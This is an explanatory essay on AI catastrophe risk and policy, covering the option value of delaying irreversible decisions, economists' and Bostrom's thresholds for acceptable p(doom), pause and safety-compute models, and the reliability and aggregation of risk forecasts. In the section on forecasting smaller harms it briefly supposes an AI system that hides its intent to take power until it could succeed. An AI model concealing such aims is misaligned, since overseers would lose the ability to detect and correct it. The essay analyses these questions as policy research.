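Economists' formal account of when to put off an irreversible decision goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which examines whether to develop a wild area when its future value is uncertain. Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to turn out to be worth $160 million or nothing. The valley is worth $80 million on average, so a choice based on averages favours the dam.

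Now suppose that in ten years people will know what the valley is worth, and that a dam built then would be worth only $90 million. If they wait, they have an even chance of keeping a valley worth $160 million or building a dam worth $90 million. The average is $125 million, compared with $100 million from building now, so they should wait. If they waited but learned nothing, they would build the dam and get $90 million, so the information adds $35 million. Economists call this the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes it from a second kind of option value, the net gain from waiting. Here that is $25 million, the $35 million from the information minus the $10 million lost by delaying the dam.

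Building an AI system that might take over the world is a more extreme version of building the dam. If people wait, they can still build it later, but if they build it and it kills everyone, nobody can use what they would have learned by waiting. Waiting has this advantage only if people study the danger in the meantime and learn something about it.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to hold back on prevention. The OECD points out that policy costs may be irreversible too, as with equipment that has only one use, and mentions investment in fishing fleets. A government that builds an expensive system to monitor today's AI chips can't get its money back if later AI runs on different hardware. But that loss is bounded, a country can recover from it, and it is far smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. Someone whose p(doom) is one in a million might still refuse to pay for the system, but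 at 10 percent the possible waste is a weak reason to wait.

A pause in AI development might also be hard to reverse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI is advancing quickly because of a surge of investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away, leaving progress to depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. The author considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. Investors might stay away for years, but the chips, the published research and the existing models would remain. Restarting after a slump would be slower and more expensive but still possible, which it would not be after extinction.

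Measures that keep both choices available avoid much of this conflict. Joseph Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, makes a strong case for one such measure in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He calls it "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Inspectors and agreed procedures for a halt would cost something even if never used, but putting them in place would not commit anyone to a halt.

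The option to halt AI development may become less valuable with time. Carlsmith notes that AI development depends on large amounts of computing power from a specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to control it. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes their control can produce more capable AI. Ord adds that by 2035 American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. Either change would make a halt harder to enforce, so governments have a reason to develop the means of enforcing one soon, even if they hope never to use them.

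### What to do with the extra time

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down now but argues that a pause made little sense then, because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

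He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, and they used it to improve alignment. On this view, the case for waiting depends on how much people learn in the meantime, so a high p(doom) in 2023 would not have justified a pause if researchers would have learned little from it.

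The researcher Tom Davidson tentatively suggests that a pause could plausibly be ten times as useful once AI is capable enough to help solve the problems, and he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He thinks that pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. If he is right about the factor of ten, waiting is better as long as a later pause, before it is too late, is more than a tenth as likely as one today. But he accepts that quibbling over the date could make any pause less likely, and he supports efforts to bring one closer.

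Supporters of the 2023 letter can reply that much of the necessary work did not require better models. The institute wanted time to create new institutions, monitor hardware, develop the capacity to audit AI systems and write safety standards. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists the seven recommendations the institute published that April, including mandatory outside audits, national AI agencies and legal liability for harm. Amodei's objection applies directly to only one of the seven, more money for technical safety research. His own September 2026 plan begins by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which resembles the first item on the 2023 list. If governments had created an audit system in 2023, today's companies would not have to spend part of a slowdown setting one up.

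This reply is a convincing argument for preparing in 2023, but a less convincing one for halting training. Governments could have set up agencies and audits while companies kept building models, and six months is a short time to create an institution. A pause would have helped mainly by delaying the danger. For laws and inspectors, six months gained in 2023 are as useful as six months gained in 2026, provided that companies don't catch up afterwards. But research on capable models benefits only from extra time when those models exist, which an early pause doesn't provide. Amodei is therefore probably right about most alignment research and wrong to suggest that nobody could have used the time.

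Pausing later is also difficult because nobody knows how late is too late. In a statement a year after its letter, the Future of Life Institute objected that even careful companies keep experimenting until the danger is obvious, and compared this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) likens Amodei's slowdown to driving more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. Models become more useful for safety research as they approach the dangerous level, so the most productive time to pause is just before they reach it, which is also the easiest time to miss.

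Even with today's models, a slowdown of a year or two may be too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Lifland thinks a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to allow time for negotiations. Better models may speed up alignment research, but they do much less to shorten the time rival governments need to agree on terms and learn to verify them.

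## At what probability is it worth delaying advanced AI?

Delaying advanced AI long enough to make it safe would also postpone any benefits it could bring. About 170,000 people die every day, and some supporters of fast development expect AI to prevent many of these deaths. Several economists and philosophers have therefore calculated how high the risk of catastrophe can be before the benefits no longer justify it. Their thresholds range from well under 1 percent to 97 percent.

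### Building AI now or never

The simplest models allow only two choices, building advanced AI now or never building it. Let A be the value of the future without advanced AI, and B the value of the future if it goes well. Suppose that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If the probability of catastrophe is p, building is the better choice when

(1 − p) × B > A

so the highest risk worth taking is

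1 − A/B

The threshold is 50 percent if success would double the value of the future, and about 1 percent if success would make it only 1 percent better.

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In the version he later summarised, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Suppose people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption, so that each doubling of consumption is worth the same however rich they are. The future with successful AI is then worth one and a half times the future without it, so society should accept a risk of up to about 33 percent.

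With stronger risk aversion, the threshold falls to 2 percent or less. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. At a coefficient of 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and each doubling of consumption only halves the remaining distance to it. People who are already rich then gain little from growth and lose a great deal by dying. As Jones puts it, people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen TV.

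The threshold rises again if AI also saves lives. Jones finds that even people with a coefficient of 3 should accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI would halve mortality. For someone who cares only about staying alive, dying from AI is no worse than dying of cancer. Suppose such a person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year and values each year 1 percent less than the one before. A lifetime of steady well-being is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at today's value. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years, so the person would break even at a risk of 1 − 50/67, which is also about 25 percent.

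Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much lower threshold. They compare growth of 1.75 percent a year without advanced AI with growth of 30 percent if AI takes over the main economic decisions and serves people well. In their preferred case, where the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5 and people discount the future by 3 percent a year, society should accept a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, AI would be worth building only if people could expect at least 196 years before it happened.

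The 0.28 percent threshold depends heavily on how good the model assumes life is today. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. At the usual value of a statistical life, a person's whole remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each of 40 remaining years. Replacing 430 with 4.5 in the same equations raises the threshold from 0.28 to about 20 percent.

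| Coefficient of risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's threshold | Threshold if a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

Greater risk aversion still lowers the threshold, as it does for Jones. But if AI brought 30 percent growth, the value governments normally put on life would not justify a limit close to 0.28 percent.

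*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) reaches a threshold at the other extreme. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the probability of catastrophe was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

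The threshold is considerably lower if the medical benefit is smaller. If life expectancy rose only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. These thresholds apply to the chance that AI kills everyone, not to a p(doom) that includes a permanent loss of control.

### Building it now or later

Even when the risk of launching superintelligence is well below the 97 percent threshold, it can be better to wait if waiting would make the launch safer. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and would be 10 percent in ten years. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching today gives the average person a 50 percent chance of 1,400 more years of life, or 700 years in expectation. If the world waits ten years, about 78 percent of people live to see the launch, and each of them has a 90 percent chance of surviving it. Including the years lived before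 the launch, the average person can then expect about 990 more years. Launching today is far better than never launching, which gives 40 years, but much worse than waiting.

To find out when waiting stops being worthwhile, consider a delay of one year. Let p be the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and suppose that a year of safety work removes a fraction g of it. Waiting then lowers the risk by g × p. But a share m of the population dies during the year, and each of these people loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. Waiting is therefore better as long as

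g × p > m × (1 − p)

With 40 years of life left on average, m is 1/40, or 2.5 percent. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the two sides are equal at a risk of 20 percent:

0.1 × 0.20 = 0.025 × 0.80

The world should wait another year if the risk of catastrophe is above 20 percent, but at lower risks the deaths during that year outweigh the gain in safety. Bostrom's full formula treats time as continuous and includes the few deaths that would still occur after a successful launch, which lowers the break-even risk to about 19 percent.

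The same rule gives the fall in risk that would justify a one-year delay:

| Risk from launching today | Fall needed to justify a year's delay | Share of the risk this represents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 points | Impossible |
| 5% | 2.4 points | About half |
| 10% | 2.3 points | 23% |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 points | 3% |
| 75% | 0.6 points | 1% |

A higher probability of catastrophe strengthens the case for delay in two ways. Delay can remove more risk, and the people who die while waiting lose less, because a launch would probably have killed them anyway. If the probability is below about 2.4 percent, existing people would lose more from a year's delay than they would gain, even if the delay removed the whole risk.

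The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of them:

| Yearly fall in risk | Discount rate | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 1% | 3% | No delay | No delay | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | None | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
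| 10% | 3% | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | None | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay is short when safety work is very productive, because it is soon finished. The best delay is also short, or zero, when safety work achieves almost nothing, unless the risk is very high. Long delays make sense when safety work is slow but still productive enough to be worth waiting for.

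A person's starting estimate of the risk affects how long they should wait, but not the level of risk at which they should stop waiting. If the risk falls by a tenth each year and nobody discounts the future, someone who starts at 50 percent waits 9.4 years and someone who starts at 80 percent waits 13.8. Both then launch at a risk of about 19 percent. On these assumptions, the average living person gains from launching at that point, though many people would find it monstrous to launch a technology with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

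Discounting usually lengthens the delay. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, the distant centuries that a cure for ageing would add lose much of their value, while the next few decades, which a catastrophe would take away, keep most of theirs. The break-even risk therefore falls from 19 to 15 percent. But discounting can also make people impatient for a better life. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the discount rate is still 3 percent, and the risk falls by a tenth each year, people should launch at once when the risk starts at 20 percent and wait 6.7 years when it starts at 50 percent. If extra years also become less valuable as a life gets longer, those delays rise to 1.1 and 8.4 years.

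Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate, as the earlier debate about pausing in 2023 or in 2026 suggests. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers have just become able to build human-level AI but have not yet released it. By studying the system, they lower the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for nearly four months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the 25 percent rate does. If it starts at 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years.

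Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he would even speed up development, to reach the productive period of safety research sooner. If human-level AI is five years away and the risk is 20 percent, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than otherwise, even with a pause of 1.3 years. The model accounts for the safety work lost by hurrying, but not for any danger that hurrying creates, such as companies cutting corners. Bostrom also doubts that anyone could change the arrival date that much, and warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

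### Whose lives count, and how long they would be

Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis but says a full judgement would have to consider them. In a 2003 paper, he showed that even very long delays could be the best choice if they lowered existential risk and all future people counted equally.

Someone who cares about humanity's whole future should not count each year of delay as a 2.5 percent loss in the waiting rule, because humanity carries on through the children of those who die. The main danger in waiting is then that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1 percent a year and successful AI would eliminate it. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, the break-even risk is 0.001/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 1 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the world should wait nearly 30 years, compared with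 about eight months on Bostrom's view. This assumes safety research keeps up the same pace throughout, and the wait would be shorter if progress stopped.

People alive today may also care about their descendants, so the person-affecting view doesn't have to be selfish. Bostrom thinks this changes little on balance, because an old person might accept a delay for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild might want an earlier launch for the grandparent's.

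A surgical patient normally decides whether to have the operation, but launching advanced AI would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. It would also affect people unequally, because those with fewer years left are more likely to die during a delay. If each year of delay cuts the risk of AI catastrophe by a tenth, someone with ten years left, who faces a yearly death rate of about 10 percent, would do better to wait only if the risk is above 50 percent. For someone with 60 years left, the threshold is about 14 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, the first person gains from an immediate launch and the second would do better to wait.

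Bostrom argues that extra concern for the worst off favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and often the least time to wait. This is a serious reason to consider the harm of delay, but it doesn't justify risking the lives of people who would rather wait, just as a surgeon may not operate on a healthy 20-year-old to benefit her grandfather.

Growiec and Prettner add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose public behaviour suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition may also push them to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Even if Bostrom's calculation is right for the average person, these decision-makers may launch advanced AI well before his break-even point.

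Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from superintelligence raising life expectancy to 1,400 years, and nobody knows whether it would. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the break-even risk for waiting would be about 6 percent under his formula, instead of 19. A delay would be easier to justify because people who died during it would lose much less.

The argument also weakens if medicine can slow ageing without superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, because most people alive now could expect to live that long.

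Long delays would be more attractive if life beyond about 70 added little, as some people think. Bostrom rejects this view partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weak evidence that they would risk it for a chance of living for centuries, since they were reluctant to trade even a little of it for better health.

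### A limit on both risk and delay

Bostrom's tables assume a known rate of safety progress, but a government would have to act without knowing it. Gan asks whether a regulator could then promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and to limit the delay. The model covers the AI Futures Project's 18-month period of full-speed development, with its 75 percent risk of catastrophe. It limits the delay of any advance in AI to 12 months, because the group estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped.

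At full speed, a company in the model uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent to build stronger AI models and 5 percent for safety research. The knowledge gained from safety research makes every later AI model less dangerous. The combined hazard from three companies has a ceiling of 4.92 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent each.

To bring the final and most dangerous model below the ceiling, safety research must cut its hazard by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings. On Gan's central assumption, each halving takes 2.9 months if a company puts all its computing power into safety, so the reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could bring the model below the ceiling in that time.

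Gan proposes that companies stop developing stronger models and serving customers for a year, and use all their computing power for safety research. A company's computing power would quadruple in that time, so it could then develop models at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. It lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent at that level of productivity, and to 2 percent at the level Gan assumes. Customers would get no service from these companies for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. On Bostrom's view, when the risk is 75 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by even 0.6 percentage points, so a fall of 67 points would justify it many times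 over.

The model's most important inputs are one group's judgements, so the 8 percent is not a forecast. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year that a rival would need. It also judged that independent safety assessments, with a government cap on each company's risk, would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research would then have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and Gan calls the numbers judgements, not estimates.

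If safety research is less productive than assumed, staying below the ceiling requires much longer delays. A company that slows down just enough to do so needs 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 at half that and 52 at a quarter. A rival would have caught up long before 52 months had passed. If safety research achieves nothing, delay can raise the risk by adding months of exposure. In one such case, strict limits on the computing power for building stronger models add 5.4 percentage points to the risk.

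In Gan's model, a lower p(doom) doesn't make the two promises easier to keep. When Gan reruns the model with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent, the required productivity stays the same, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If a regulator set a fixed ceiling instead, a lower risk would make it easier to meet.

Some of the reduction in risk may not require a delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly in the early months, while keeping the development of stronger models on schedule. Under similar assumptions, this lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would normally get during the period. The case for a delay should count only the reduction in risk beyond what companies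 could achieve without one.

### Why the thresholds differ

Changing Bostrom's assumptions one at a time shows which matter most for the decision to wait. The table starts with his model without discounting, in which the risk falls by a tenth a year.

| Change to the assumptions | Wait while the risk is above |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 15% |
| Life expectancy rises to 60 years, not 1,400 | 6% |
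| The risk falls by 1% a year | 69% |
| The risk falls by 50% a year | 3% |
| All future generations count, and other dangers destroy humanity with a probability of 0.1% a year | 1% |

Differences in values explain much of the spread. Stronger risk aversion lowers Jones's threshold from 33 percent to 2 percent or less, and counting future generations lowers the break-even risk for waiting from 19 percent to about 1 percent. The expected benefits also matter, because people who expect AI only to make them richer should accept much less risk than people who expect it to cure ageing, unless extra wealth matters a great deal to them.

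The productivity of safety research makes the largest difference for people who count only those alive today, moving the break-even risk in the table from 3 to 69 percent. It also determines whether Gan's regulator can keep both promises. It matters less for people who count future generations. They should wait at any risk above about 9 percent, even if safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year.

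The median researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5 percent. At that level, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it removes about half the risk. For someone who counts all future generations, it is worthwhile if it removes a fiftieth of the risk.

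## Are the estimates reliable enough to act on?

A threshold of 19 percent or 0.28 percent is useful only if we can tell whether the risk is above or below it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can tell, and that governments should leave p(doom) figures out of their decisions.

### What would justify a number

When a government stops companies from publishing powerful AI models, it burdens people who may not share its fears. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic government owes those people an explanation. If the policy rests on a probability, the forecaster has to justify it with past cases, theory or a proven record of good judgement.

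Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. For AI catastrophe, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

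A good enough theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often huge ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

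The remaining way to estimate the probability is by judgement. A forecaster with a good record on elections would not convince anyone that aliens will land within a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI catastrophe just as remote from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves. Overestimating rare events also barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1 percent. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the first would need about a hundred million questions to come out reliably ahead on the logarithmic score and about a trillion on the Brier score, two common measures of forecasting accuracy.

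Those numbers are enormous partly because of the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart using the logarithmic score. But rarer events require more questions. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below one in a million would take about ten million, and even then, accuracy on other rare events might not carry over to AI.

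Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives unsure forecasters a reason to err on the high side, because its penalty is unlimited when someone calls an event impossible and it happens.

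They still want governments to act, through policies that suit a range of possible risks and do good even if the risk is negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. They would use forecasts of nearer and more ordinary things, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build up a track record on those.

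### Doubt in both directions

A reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and if a policy is required to do good when the risk is negligible, it should also be required to do good when the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. But that principle only determines who must justify their position. It isn't evidence that AI is safe, and it is weaker when an activity may endanger people who never agreed to it.

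Some forecasters defend using numbers on the grounds that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vague one, and that numbers at least show how much two people disagree. Numbers also let people follow a changing situation. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised it to 45 percent by late January and 70 percent on 11 February, while commentators still disagreed with each other. Russia invaded on 24 February.

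That forecast was useful even though no earlier war was quite like this one. But the forecasters found out within months whether they were right, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) admit in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

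Harford thinks there are serious discussions to have about regulating AI and preventing it from killing everyone, but he doubts that trading p(doom) figures is a good way to start them. His objection would hold even if the figures were accurate. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Even if the forecast was exactly right, the company would not have learned from it that laptops and games consoles were coming. Harford's doubt seems right, since people can give the same figure while fearing different things that call for different remedies. A number is more useful later, when someone has proposed a measure and has to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks.

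### How earlier forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* came out, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
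| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may have expected more from technology in general, which would explain why they were closer on AI and further off on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

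The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various dangers by 2100 were all close to zero. Their accuracy therefore gives no reason to favor either the experts' 3 percent estimate for extinction from AI or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

Later forecasts also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution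 to one of them in September 2026. Errors like this undermine a low p(doom) that depends on slow progress, but not one that depends on the belief that people will be able to control very capable AI.

### Forecasts made by AI

AI models now estimate these risks too. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models search the web every week and submit probabilities with their reasons. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, the institute's launch post, gives the medians of four models' estimates on 10 September 2026 for a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity. The human experts answered similar questions a few months earlier.

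| Cause and forecaster | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to the models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI, according to human experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause, according to the models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause, according to human experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The four models' estimates for AI by 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Harford's figure of under 5 percent probably comes from another weekly run.

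The models also forecast much smaller harms, which by Harford's account start at about a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. Each level counts deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, with $220 billion in damage equal to 100,000 deaths. Harford sees an advantage in forecasting smaller harms, because people can observe whether they occur. If AI caused ten times as many of them by 2030 as the models predicted, everyone would have a reason to distrust the models' figures for larger harms.

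Astronomers can learn about large asteroids from small ones because both obey the same physics. Cyberattacks may also grow regularly enough for smaller ones to be informative about larger ones. However, an AI system that meant to take power might cause no trouble until it could succeed, and in that case a decade without incidents would be weak evidence that the risk was low.

There are other reasons for caution about the models. Although one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary questions in July 2026, Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters both keep underestimating AI progress. According to the same source, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

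The models can also err in the opposite direction. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the early part of data series that grow ever faster and may then collapse, including simulated epidemics and American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962. The more capable models did worse at forecasting a range of values far ahead, because they set the top of the range too high. Yes-or-no questions did not reveal this fault. Damage from AI could follow the same pattern if it grew quickly until governments or companies brought it under control.

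Agreement between models is also weak evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the question from the survey by Grace and colleagues. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for human researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including earlier surveys. If so, the same answer from a hundred models is little more evidence than the answer from one.

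### Averaging 20 percent and 0.12 percent

Suppose an official has no reason to trust the concerned side of the 2023 collaboration, at 20 percent, more than the sceptics, at 0.12 percent. The ordinary, arithmetic average is

(20 + 0.12) / 2 ≈ 10 percent

and the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is

√(20 × 0.12) ≈ 1.5 percent

The arithmetic average suits an expected-value decision if the official gives each side an even chance of being right. If a coin toss decides between two urns of 10,000 balls, one with 2,000 black balls and the other with 12, the chance of drawing a black ball is 2,012 in 20,000, or about 10 percent. A person who offered bets at 1.5 percent would lose money on average. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic average for two experts who say 1 and 10 percent. If the official trusts one side more, the average can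 be weighted. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the sceptics are right should act on 0.9 × 0.12 plus 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 percent.

Supporters of the geometric mean instead assume that both sides interpret the same evidence and both make errors. Errors near the bottom of the scale are lopsided, since someone whose best judgement would be 0.1 percent can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by only a tenth of a point. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors therefore push a simple average towards 50 percent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds arguably avoids this, and gives 1.7 percent here. It was also more accurate than simple averaging on 69 geopolitical questions answered by some 1,300 forecasters.

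A very low estimate can pull the geometric mean down sharply, though. If the sceptics had said 0.0001 percent, the arithmetic average would still be 10 percent, but the geometric mean would drop to about 0.04 percent. One side could bring the result close to zero just by being extremely confident. The arithmetic average has the opposite weakness, since the higher figure almost entirely determines it. It still seems the better choice for the 2023 groups, because they hold rival views of how the world works and so resemble the two urns. An official who suspects the concerned group of exaggerating can give its estimate less weight.

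The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* puts the risk at 1.6 percent, a figure that depends on the same choice. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain. A computer then picked one of the answers at random for each step, multiplied them, and repeated this thousands of times. More than half of the results were below 3 percent, since one low estimate is enough to make the whole product low.

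For example, if a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 5 or 95 percent, the probability of both is below 5 percent in three cases out of four and about 90 percent in the fourth. The risk is probably low, but the average is 25 percent, which is the figure to use for betting. The essay's 1.6 percent comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean of the same results is 9.65 percent, and critics replied that decisions about money should use it.

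The essay emphasizes the spread of estimates more than any average. Low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different strategies, so it recommends spending much more on finding out which one we live in. That is good advice if we can find out, but the spread comes from disagreement among 42 people, which may not correspond to any fact about AI. Leaving out outlying answers also raised the 1.6 percent estimate to about 7 percent. The essay warns against treating even 1.6 percent as small, since people would think very hard before donating bone marrow if it carried that risk of death.

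### Deciding without a reliable number

An unreliable estimate can still settle a decision if every plausible figure is on the same side of the threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, the government values each life at $10 million, and a programme would remove one hundredth of the risk. Leaving out any discount for later benefits, these are the most the government should pay:

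| Probability of catastrophe | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | $40 billion |
| 1.5% | $500 billion |
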